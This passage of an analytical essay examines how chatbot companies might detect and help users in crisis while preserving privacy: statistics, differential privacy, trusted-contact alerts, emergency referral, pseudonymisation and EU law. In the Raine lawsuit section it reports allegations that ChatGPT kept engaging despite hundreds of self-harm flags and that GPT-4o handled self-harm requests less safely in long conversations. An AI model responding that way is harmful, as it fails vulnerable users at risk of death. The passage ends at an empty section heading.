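Let m be the average number of conversations per user during the week, and k the average number of severe conversations per affected user. Then

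share of users affected = share of conversations affected × m / k.

Suppose that users have six conversations a week on average. The same measured rate then fits very different populations:

| Severe conversations per affected user | Share of users affected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 300 |
| 12 | 1 in 600 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 involving severe vulnerability. This is a count of conversations, not people. If people in crisis return repeatedly, there are fewer of them than the count suggests, and each needs more help. If they mention the crisis once and then go back to everyday questions, there are many more of them. A company would plan differently for each case.

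OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. That is a share of users, so it can't be compared directly with the figure for Claude. Even if the two companies had used the same definition, the figures wouldn't show that Claude's users are in trouble twice as often.

Single transcripts make trends hard to explain as well. Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of vulnerability increased substantially over the period, but the researchers couldn't tell whether users were in more trouble, had become more willing to talk about it, or were different people from those who had given ratings a year earlier. Following the same users over time would help separate these explanations.

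Clio already has to count separate accounts to apply its minimum, which is part of what counting people requires. Anthropic could draw a random sample of accounts instead of conversations and publish how many had at least one severe conversation. Software would need to link each user's conversations during the analysis, but the published figure wouldn't reveal the links. Anthropic suggests that studying disempowerment user by user could help it build safeguards that respond to sustained patterns, because its current ones mostly judge individual exchanges. However, the privacy standard for its outside research programme is based on each study drawing a fresh random sample, and the company says it would have to revisit that standard if it supported research that followed users over time.

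In its study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI removed identifying details from messages, excluded users under 18, and let researchers link ChatGPT use to employment data only for groups of at least 100 users. Groups of that size work for studying what managers use ChatGPT for, for example. But if one user in 300 were in a severe crisis, an occupation would need about 30,000 users in the data to have a group of 100 in crisis. And if OpenAI relied on stated ages to exclude minors, it would have missed Maya, whose account lists her age as 19.

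### When a pattern is split into small groups

Minimum group sizes cause the most trouble when an analyst divides a rare pattern further. Take severe "reality distortion", in which the chatbot confirms a user's delusions or presents invented information as fact. Anthropic puts its rate at about one conversation in 1,300. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, that gives

100,000 / 1,300 ≈ 77 cases.

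Suppose the analyst sorts these cases by topic, such as health, relationships and work, and they fall evenly across ten topics. Each topic has about eight cases. If the system hides any group of fewer than 20 (an assumed figure), it hides all ten groups, although the analyst can still report the total of 77.

A larger sample solves this particular problem:

| Conversations in the sample | Cases in total | Average per topic | Topics that pass a minimum of 20 |
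|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 77 | 8 | None |
| 250,000 | 192 | 19 | Some, by luck |
| 1,500,000 | 1,154 | 115 | All |

The 250,000 in the middle row is roughly the sample that each outside research team received in Anthropic's 2026 programme. The company's own researchers had 1.5 million conversations for their study, so they could see detail that outsiders would miss. But even in the larger sample, splitting ten topics by 15 languages brings the average group back down to eight.

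Real cases wouldn't spread so evenly. Disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software. A few topics might therefore meet the minimum while the rest stayed hidden. A reader could then conclude that the problem occurs only in the visible topics, when it is just more common there.

Overall totals can be useful even when they are tiny. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports, from a sample of 250,000 conversations, that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations and broke Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002%. Those shares correspond to at most 25 and five conversations, respectively. A total of five reveals very little about anyone if it isn't linked to a place or an age group. It is also imprecise, because a count of five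 is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about two to 12.

But publishing totals can reveal the size of a hidden group. If an analyst reports 192 cases overall and 185 across nine of the ten topics, anyone can work out that the hidden topic has seven. Anthropic's appendix gives a similar example: if 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, exactly one must show high. The company doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, organisation or small group. A stricter publisher would also hide a second topic, which would leave readers with less information.

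The Imperial College team couldn't identify a user, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software because the group's description echoed the software's own wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. If the minimum were ten times as large, a rare pattern would need a sample ten times as large to remain visible.

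### Noise and small groups

Differential privacy replaces judgments about which groups are safe with a mathematical guarantee. An analyst adds random noise to the results so that nobody can tell from them whether any one record was in the data. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system that gives this guarantee for summaries of chatbot conversations. Formally, if two datasets x and x′ differ by one conversation, then for any possible set of outputs E,

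Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ,

where M is the whole analysis. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise, and δ is a small allowance for cases where the first term fails.

For a simple count, the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is about 1.4/ε, whatever the group's size. At ε = 0.2, a single conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.22, and the noise is typically about seven. A total of 77 would still be informative, since the published figure would usually fall between 70 and 84, but a topic with eight cases could easily be published as one or 15. Like a minimum group size, differential privacy therefore works poorly for small groups, but it makes their counts unreliable instead of removing them.

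Urania adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group whose noisy size is below a threshold. With the figures above and a threshold of 20, a group of eight would pass about 5% of the time, and an empty group about 1% of the time. If an empty group passes, Urania gives it random keywords, because treating it differently would reveal that it was empty. An analyst looking for rare patterns might therefore find one that doesn't exist.

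The system also writes its descriptions using only a fixed list of keywords. In the versions that build this list privately from users' conversations, it has about 200 keywords, and a term is likely to be included only if enough conversations support it. "Anxiety" probably would be, but "foster care" might not, and then no description could mention it.

Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, so it is weaker for users with many conversations. For a user with n conversations in the data, the factor grows from e^ε to e^(n × ε). At ε = 0.2, the factor is 2.7 for five conversations and 55 for 20. Someone who turns to a chatbot every night of a crisis would therefore have much less protection than someone who used it once. The standard remedy is to limit how many conversations each user can contribute, but this requires the company to know which conversations came from the same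 user.

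## Getting from a warning sign to the person

Counting vulnerable users helps a company plan, but to help any one of them, it has to respond to that user. The identifying information it needs depends on the type of response.

| Response | Identity the company needs | Could it reach Maya? |
|---|---|---|
| A safer answer or a helpline number in the chat | None, apart from a country for the helpline | Yes, at once |
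| A check at the next visit | A link between conversations | Yes, if she returns to the same account |
| An alert to a parent or chosen contact | Contact details that somebody gave beforehand | Only if somebody had set this up |
| Emergency services | Who the user is and where they are now | Perhaps, through the phone number she typed |

The responses further down the table also do more harm when the alarm is false. As with moving accounts to ChatGPT's teen version, the more harm a needless response does compared with a missed one, the surer the company should be before it acts. If showing a helpline number needlessly is a thousandth as bad as withholding it from somebody who needs it, the company should show the number to anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of being in danger. If sending the police needlessly is a third as bad as failing to send them when they are needed, the threshold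 is 25%. The detector in the earlier example, whose alarms were right 12% of the time, would be accurate enough for showing the number but not for sending the police.

### Help inside the chat

ChatGPT gives people who express suicidal intent the number of a crisis line. THE Journal (2025) lists 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. Choosing the right one requires only the user's country. At the end of 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement for Claude, in which a small model scans the current conversation and a banner points the user to local helplines.

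OpenAI also changes ChatGPT's answers in two ways that don't require the user's name or account. In September 2025 it announced that it would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen, because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The next month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had made responses that fell short of the company's own standards 65% to 80% less common.

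In-chat help can fail even when the system has the full conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violated those safeguards.

A check at the next visit also requires memory. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only over time. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without them. To carry over between conversations, a summary must be linked to an account or a pseudonym, but not to the user's name. The studies of linked histories suggest that such a summary could make a vague message much easier to interpret. Somebody who uses ChatGPT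 without logging in would not get this check.

### Too many warnings for people to read

The more intrusive responses usually involve a human reviewer, so the number of warnings matters. In an initial analysis in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer estimate. If the share of users has stayed the same, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million who show explicit signs of suicidal planning.

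Even with a detector that never raised a false alarm, reading the conversations of the original 1.2 million users at ten minutes per user would take 200,000 hours a week, or the full working time of 5,000 people. The detector in the earlier example would flag about 9 million of the 800 million users, and the company would need about 38,000 reviewers.

A company can reduce this number by flagging only the most serious cases or by offering human review only to people who have asked for it. OpenAI does both in its alert system for adults.

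### Alerts to a parent or a chosen contact

Since May 2026, adults using ChatGPT have been able to name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in danger. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) says the contact has a week to accept the invitation. If software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or app message.

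In the alert, OpenAI tells the contact that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asks them to check in, but shares no chat details. OpenAI doesn't need the user's legal name or address for this to work, because the contact knows who the user is and probably where to find them.

Human review can make these alerts much more accurate. OpenAI hasn't published real rates, but suppose hypothetically that reviewers passed on 90% of the earlier detector's true cases and 10% of its false alarms. Among a million users, that would leave 1,215 people in danger and about 1,000 others, raising precision from 12% to 55%. But the reviewers have to read intimate conversations. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death* reports that Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, has warned that human moderation would raise privacy concerns. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers'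 Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026 alleging that "strangers" at outside companies read millions of chats without consent.

Parents can get similar alerts about signs of acute distress, but only if their account is linked to the teenager's. Chakarian reported that these alerts have sometimes failed to reach parents. A separate setting makes ChatGPT more cautious about sensitive topics but doesn't let parents see the conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*.

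Both kinds of alert work only if someone set them up before the crisis. Someone as secretive as Sophie Rottenberg may not name a contact. Maya's foster mother would have had to link their accounts, and Maya's account lists her age as 19. At that stated age, she could name her own trusted contact, perhaps an older cousin. Users can also remove their contact at any time, which protects someone who chose a partner and later came to fear them, but also lets a user in crisis remove the one person OpenAI could have alerted.

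### Emergency services

In September 2025 OpenAI was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But later that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

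OpenAI already had human reviewers for threats against other people and was willing to involve the police, as it did with the Florida man who described plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. But it doesn't accept that it must always do so. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence could give companies a reason to monitor chats less closely, since it would be harder to make if their staff had read the chats.

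An ambulance crew needs an address, and a chatbot company may not have one. Users can make up an email address, and an IP address usually identifies only a city or a provider. Maya's message contains a better lead, the phone number of the house, though she included it to ask that nobody call. The company could read the number during the chat, but redaction would remove it from the stored transcript.

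Reaching a user at risk is harder from another country. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His father's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). To alert them, an American company would have had to identify the right service in Lebanon and give it a usable location.

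### The Raine case

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide raises the question of whether better detection would have been enough. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, later set out the claims more fully in the *First Amended Complaint*. These are allegations, not findings, and OpenAI disputes that it caused his death.

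The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Adam sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline", but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

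If this is accurate, de-identification had nothing to do with the failure. OpenAI had Adam's account, his age and his linked history, and even if it had ignored every score below 90%, it would have had 23 occasions to act. The complaint presents the scores as OpenAI's own records, but the court may have to establish which of them existed at the time, because outside developers can use OpenAI's moderation software to score a conversation long afterwards.

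But the complaint describes one signal that the software missed. Hours before he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of the means he was about to use, and it scored 0% for self-harm risk. His earlier conversations included dozens of discussions of the same method. The software could have linked the photograph to those conversations, but the image score doesn't seem to have taken them into account.

Adam's escalation is much clearer in his weekly number of flags than in the share of his messages that the software flagged. According to the complaint, his use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. His flags grew at a roughly similar rate, so the flagged share may have changed very little. A company can count one user's weekly flags only if it knows which messages came from that user.

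The complaint cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, as further evidence that GPT-4o handled context badly. Its success rate on requests for self-harm instructions was 100% when testers sent a single message but 73.5% in conversations with several turns.

Responding in court in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

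Both accounts imply that ChatGPT often recognised the danger. The two sides disagree about whether repeatedly advising him to seek help was adequate, and whether a different response would have saved him. On the evidence so far, the main alleged failure is what OpenAI did with the signals, although the photograph suggests that OpenAI also missed some.

A San Francisco court coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists Raine among them. Bernard and Hendrix reported four more suits in October, including the Habib family's, that were expected to join. By December there were 33 suits. The families and OpenAI were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a service or a product, which would be subject to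 the stricter standards of product liability law.

### What crisis lines do

Crisis lines have faced the same choice between privacy and rescue for decades. Callers to America's 988 Lifeline don't have to give a name. But if a counsellor believes a caller is about to die and the caller won't cooperate, the centre can ask emergency services to find them using the number they called from. The Lifeline says that under 2% of contacts involve emergency services.

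The decision arises more often among callers in the most danger than that small share suggests. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2016) examined counsellors' reports on 491 such calls. Counsellors got the caller to take part in keeping themselves safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in about a quarter.

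Other crisis lines have different rules on sending help. Trans Lifeline, an American service run by and for transgender people, promises not to call the police or an ambulance without the caller's consent. It reasons that many of its callers fear the police and would not call otherwise. People who don't want emergency services sent can choose that line, but chatbot users have usually not compared the chatbot's policy with that of other services.

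A chatbot company could follow the same steps as a good counsellor, who asks about the danger, tries to agree on a plan, and looks for the person's location only if that fails. A chatbot can ask the same questions and invite the user to share a phone number or address. Many users who agree could get help even if the company had not stored their identity beforehand.

### Fear of being identified

People do hide suicidal thoughts when they expect consequences. In *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) compared the official health screening of American soldiers returning from deployment with an anonymous survey of the same brigade. Reports of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common in the anonymous survey.

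In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy patients why they had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalized against their will. Nearly half said they would have been more honest if they had felt less at risk of that.

Neither study involved chatbots, and soldiers had careers to protect as well as their privacy. The patients' explanations of their own past behaviour may also be inaccurate. But both studies suggest that users might be less open if they knew that a conversation could lead to a police visit. The size of this effect among chatbot users is unknown, although a company could measure part of it by introducing alerts in some regions before others and comparing how often people mention suicide.

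A simple model shows how large the effect would have to be to cancel out the benefit of alerts. Let h be the value of the help a user gets in the chat, a the extra value of an alert, r the share of confiding users whom alerts reach, and s the share of users who stop confiding because alerts exist. Alerts do more good than harm if

(1 − s) × (h + r*a) > h,

which means

s < r*a / (h + r*a).

If an alert is worth twice as much as help in the chat but reaches only one user in ten, the limit on s is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If more than 17% of users in danger fell silent, the alerts would do more harm than good, even if every alert helped the person it concerned. Fewer users should fall silent under an opt-in system such as Trusted Contact, because a user who fears an alert can leave the feature off.

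Unwanted help can also harm the people who receive it. *Investigating the impact of involuntary psychiatric hospitalization on youth and young adult trust and help-seeking in pathways to care* (Jones, Gius and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 40 people aged 16 to 27 about being hospitalised against their will. Most described a loss of trust, and some had become unwilling to reveal suicidal feelings again. Interviews like these can't show how common the reaction is, but the harm they describe appears only later, when the person next needs help and doesn't ask for it.

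Stronger evidence of harm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) compared people who happened to get a doctor more inclined to hospitalise with people who got one less inclined. In cases where doctors might reasonably disagree, involuntary hospitalisation nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The finding doesn't apply to people whom almost any doctor would have admitted, and not every police visit ends in hospital. But a chatbot company deciding from text alone would face many borderline cases.

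The person who gets an alert about a teenager may be part of the problem. A parent might respond with punishment or violence, or learn from the crisis that their child is gay. Maya expects her foster mother to "freak out", which could mean anything from tears to the end of the placement. A reviewer can't tell which from the message, and an alert without chat details wouldn't mention Tess Moran or the photos. These risks are a stronger reason to let a teenager choose another trusted adult, where the law permits it, than to alert nobody when a child may be about to die.

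### What is lost when identity is deleted later

Deleting identity from stored transcripts limits what a company can do after a conversation, but not necessarily the help it gives during one. If a company removed names and user codes 30 days after each chat, ChatGPT could still offer Maya a helpline that night, and reviewers could still read her message. Trusted contacts would still get alerts, because their details are part of the account settings, not the transcript. A check at her next visit would work only if she returned within 30 days, because after that the chatbot would no longer have her earlier conversations to compare.

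Stripping identity from transcripts would harm investigations most. Adam Raine's parents learned what he had discussed with ChatGPT by searching his devices after he died, and they argue in their complaint that OpenAI's role would otherwise have stayed hidden. OpenAI uses the same linked history to support its claim that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither side could prove its account without a record that connects the messages to one user and puts them in order.

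Mathias Habib's family waited three months without information while the Lebanese security forces examined his devices. A company that could still link chat transcripts to his account could have found his conversations in that time and shared them if the law required or allowed it. If the company had deleted that link, the devices might have held the only copy that anyone could identify as his.

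## Ways to keep the signal without keeping the identity

A company has options besides storing a full history under a user's name or deleting the link between the two after 30 days. It can store a detector's result without the conversation, replace the account number with a code, keep an age band, leave the record on the user's phone, or restrict access to the key that links a code to a person. These designs protect against different intruders and help different users.

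### Run the detector first, then strip

The simplest design is to run the detector before stripping the text. The detector reads the whole conversation with the names, dates and account history in place, so stripping can't reduce its accuracy. Software then strips or deletes the text, and the company keeps a line such as "3 October, self-harm, 0.91" or "probably under 18". In Maya's case, the detector could use her stated age, her foster home and three weeks of history, and the company could then delete all three.

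Adding a user code to the stored line also preserves each user's trend. A table with one row per user per week and a count of flags would have shown the rise alleged in the Raine case without including anything he typed.

*AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) tested a cautious version of this design, in which software also replaced names, places, organisations, email addresses and phone numbers with tags before the analysis. The 82 American participants uploaded 48,495 ChatGPT and Claude conversations from 2025 and could first delete anything they didn't want to share. GPT-5 then read the users' messages and produced five topics, three "red flags", three "green flags" and a communication style for each person. OpenAI processed the text under an agreement not to retain it, and the researchers kept only the analysis.

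The most common red flag, over-reliance on AI for managing emotions and work, applied to 73.2% of participants. About 21% showed signs of using a chatbot in place of emotional support or therapy. But the system recorded three red flags for every participant, however well they were doing. The researchers didn't keep the conversations, so they can't check the flags against them.

Other choices would also matter to a crisis detector. The software cut every message at 400 characters, so it would miss a point made at the end of a long message. Each profile covered a whole year, which hides when a problem began. Nine of the 246 red flags fitted no group and the team left them out of the results, but a rare danger could easily be among flags like these.

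Participants still worried about being judged. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which collected ChatGPT and Claude histories through a similar donation tool, also names stigma around AI use as a reason people don't share their conversations. Promising to delete the text doesn't remove this worry, because analyzing it is a form of judgment.

The stored results can also be more dangerous than the text they replace, because a thief can sort a table of flags instead of having to read transcripts. With the detector in the earlier example, most users listed as having suicidal plans would be there by mistake, and a better detector couldn't correct the list once the text was gone. A company could limit the damage by storing results under short-lived codes and asking some users for permission to keep full transcripts for checking.

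### Counting inside sealed hardware

Google has deployed a system that analyzes data without letting its own staff see it, though it analyzes voice recordings, not chats. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how the system works in Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. The analysis runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that prevents the machine's owner from inspecting the data inside.

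If a user has opted in, the phone encrypts some transcripts and uploads them with a list of the programs allowed to process them. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs. Both the service and the programs run in protected hardware. There, a small language model called Gemma 3 sorts each transcript by topic. Software then counts the topics, adds random noise and gives Google only the noisy totals. The code is open source, and a public log lets outsiders check which version is running.

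The published example uses differential privacy with ε = 1 for each user, so one person's recordings, however many there are, can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. But Urania's guarantee weakens with every conversation a user adds.

Protecting whole users costs accuracy when the condition is rare. With the standard form of noise, the typical error in a count is

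√2 × c / ε,

where c is the most that one user can add to the count. If each user can add one transcript, the error at ε = 1 is about 1.4. If each can add 20, it is about 28, and a true count of 77 would typically come out somewhere between 49 and 105.

A chatbot company could use such a system to estimate how many users sound like children in danger. But no one could use the answer to find a child, because the noise hides individuals even when a question is written to single one out. Lagzdin and Ramage give no error rate for the sorting, and they acknowledge weaknesses in current protected hardware.

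### A code in place of the account number

With a secret key, a company can turn each account number into a pseudonym:

code = HMAC(secret key, account number).

HMAC, short for hash-based message authentication code, scrambles a secret key and the account number together into a fixed-length code. The same key and account always give the same code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code or work back to the account.

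The key is necessary because account numbers are easy to guess. If the company used an ordinary hash, which has no key, a thief could hash all 10 billion ten-digit numbers and look up each stolen code in the results. At a billion hashes a second, that takes ten seconds. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try. But anyone who holds the key can run the same ten-second search.

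According to PPC Land's *European data regulators release updated pseudonymisation guidelines for 2025*, the EDPB's draft calls for functions of this type, or for encryption with a secret hard enough to guess. A company can also use one key for safety work and another for research, so nobody can use the codes to link the two sets of records.

*Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, studied 100,342 conversations that people had shared through public links. It replaced identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers with hash-based placeholders, then used a locally run language model to look for other private information. The pipeline found private disclosures in 8% of the conversations and was 77.5% accurate against expert labels. Its categories included minors, mental health and trauma, so a tool built to measure privacy risks can already help find vulnerable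 users.

Hashing works less well on people's names, because "Dana Whitlock" and "Dana Whitlok" produce unrelated codes unless software merges the spellings first. And anyone who steals the transcripts can still read everything that wasn't hashed.

### When the key changes

A company can limit how much history a code connects by changing the key on a schedule and destroying the old one. Suppose a user shows one warning sign on 28 September and another on 3 October:

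| Date | Warning sign | Code with a monthly key | Code with a yearly key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Asks how dangerous a medicine is | 7F3A | B21C |
| 3 October | Asks for help with a goodbye letter | C09E | B21C |

The monthly key makes the two questions seem to come from different people, but the yearly key lets an analyst see that one person asked both within five days.

If two signs are d days apart and the key changes every L days, the chance that a key change breaks the link between them is d/L, as long as d is no larger than L. For a five-day gap, the chance is 17% with a 30-day key and 1.4% with a yearly one. For Maya's three-week gap, it is 70% and 6%. At 12 days, the median gap between repeat reports in Correia's Welsh police data, a 30-day key would break the link 40% of the time.

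A yearly key keeps more of the signal but makes people easier to recognise from what they write. Suppose an intruder knows a lot about one of a million users, and that each month of chats reveals one new fact shared by one user in 20, such as a job or a hobby. The number of other users who match falls quickly:

| Months linked | Other users who match every fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
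| 3 | 125 |
| 4 | 6 |
| 5 | Probably none |

Real users repeat themselves and the facts they share overlap, so the search would usually take longer. But some facts are much rarer than one in 20, and a mention of a foster home rules out more people than a mention of a hobby.

Overlapping keys can link signs on either side of a key change, but they are safe only if the detector uses the overlap and the company doesn't store it. The company could give each transcript two codes, one that changes on the 1st of the month and one that changes on the 15th, so that signs a few days apart always share at least one code. If both codes were stored, an intruder could use them to link a whole year of transcripts from anyone who chats every fortnight. The first code links early September to late September, and the second links late September to early October.

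Giving each user a new, unrelated code every month can still fail to keep their conversations separate if the text remains. Maya complains about the same classmate and the same photos in different conversations, so a reader could match them without a user code.

### Age bands and other coarse facts

A company can also keep a few approximate facts, such as an age band, and remove the rest. Loiseau and colleagues make this choice explicit by defining each anonymisation task as a pair (p, u), where p is what the software must hide and u is what it must preserve. They then search automatically for instructions that do both. For a crisis dataset, p might be names, places and exact ages, and u might be the age band and the seriousness of the distress. None of their five test tasks measured age band or seriousness of distress. The closest used medical exam cases and checked whether a model could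 still pick the correct diagnosis.

Facts too coarse to identify anyone on their own can do so in combination. Suppose a dataset has 200,000 users aged 13 to 15, spread evenly over 50 states. Adding each user's state narrows the group to 4,000. If one in 200 of them lives in foster care, adding that fact leaves 20. If one in 20 of those is being harassed over photos, the combination probably singles out one child. The company should therefore keep only the facts the detector needs. To count minors in crisis, the age band and the crisis flag are enough.

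An age band by itself does little to help identify a person in crisis, because it doesn't show whether anything has changed. It also can't show that someone is a repeat target.

### A record that fades or stays on the phone

A fading score avoids the sudden break when a key changes. Each new warning sign adds one point, and old points lose half their value every 14 days:

new score = old score × 2^(−days since the last sign / 14) + 1.

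The user in the earlier example would have a score of 1 on 28 September. By 3 October that point would be worth 0.78, and the second sign would raise the total to 1.78. If the signs were 60 days apart, the total would be only 1.05. The company needs to store only one number and one date for each user, and a change of month doesn't affect the score.

The choice of 14 days is arbitrary, and any choice will suit some dangers better than others. A fading score picks up a recent decline, but a suicide attempt mentioned in March counts for less than a quarter of a point a month later, when a counsellor would still want to know about it. The company could mark past attempts permanently, but that mark would do the most harm if it leaked.

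The score could be stored on the company's servers under a pseudonym, or on the user's phone. If it were on the phone, software there would update it after each chat and send the chatbot only an instruction to take extra care or a notice that the user is a minor. The company would still receive the conversation, because large models run on its servers, but it could delete the text soon afterwards without losing the warning.

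If profiles were stored only on users' devices, a thief who broke into the company's systems would find none, but someone who picked up a user's phone might. For a woman whose partner checks her phone, a record that she has asked about shelters is more dangerous there than on a server. Losing the phone also means losing the profile, and a profile on a family tablet mixes information about several people.

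The phone could alert a trusted contact without involving the company, but more of the alerts would be false because no trained reviewer would check them first.

### A key under lock

An analyst working with coded transcripts sometimes finds a person who needs help. Sealed relinking lets the company trace that one code, but only after someone outside the analyst's team approves and records the request.

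The EDPB (2025) gives a medical example in a summary of its pseudonymisation guidelines. Hospitals supply patient data, and a board decides which research projects may use it. A data centre gives the researchers coded records inside a secure system, while a separate trust centre holds the means to reverse the codes. If the researchers discover a risk that patients should know about, the trust centre reverses the codes and the hospital contacts the patients, so the researchers never need to learn who the patients are.

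A chatbot company could copy this arrangement by splitting its key k in two. It picks a random number a of the same length and computes b = k ⊕ a, which flips the bits of k wherever a has a 1. One office holds a and another holds b. Neither office can recover k alone, but together they can, since b ⊕ a = k. To trace a code, the two offices combine their numbers, compute the code for each account and stop when one matches. A log would record who asked for each trace, why, and what happened next.

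The design works for dangers that develop slowly. If an analyst notices that one user has described three different investment "advisers" since spring, waiting a day for approval does little harm, and the warning letters in the American mail-fraud trial show that contacting victims can work. The design is too slow for Maya's worst night, because a board that meets once a month can't approve a request within the hour.

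Sealed relinking also works only if requests are rare. If every alarm from the earlier detector went to the two offices, approval would become a formality. A company that uses this method should publish how often it opens the seal and how often the person turns out to need help.

### When a coded transcript is still personal data

Under European law, whether a coded transcript is personal data can depend on who holds it. The leading case, EDPS v SRB, began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without having told the commenters that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found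 that the SRB should have told them.

In September 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, largely sided with the supervisor in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). It held that the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the comments, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could later identify the writers. But the court also held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the codes really prevent that recipient from identifying the people behind it. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions, but the GDPR uses the same definitions, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

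The EDPB's draft guidelines of early 2025 had been stricter, treating coded data as personal even when another organisation held the means of decoding it, as PPC Land reports. The board was still working on the guidelines after the ruling, and 115 people gave their views at an event that December, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

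The EDPB's 2026 draft on anonymisation shows how the ruling might apply to chats. A company that holds the key must treat its coded transcripts as personal data, and so must a contractor who reads them on the company's behalf. A university that receives them for its own research can judge from its own position whether they are personal data, but a contractual promise not to identify anyone doesn't count as a legal ban on doing so. The content of the transcripts would also have to identify nobody, which is a hard test for messages like Maya's.

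A safety profile would almost certainly fail that test too. In one of the board's examples, an advertising firm receives only codes and lists of visited pages, but the people behind the codes still count as identified because the firm uses the codes to choose each person's adverts. A safety profile is likewise meant to let a chatbot treat one user differently from others. The company would therefore need a legal basis for the profile and would have to tell users about it, however good the code. The board adds that companies should not call data "de-identified" if people are still identifiable.

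These rules may change. The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. They can't begin final talks until the European Parliament settles its position.

### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

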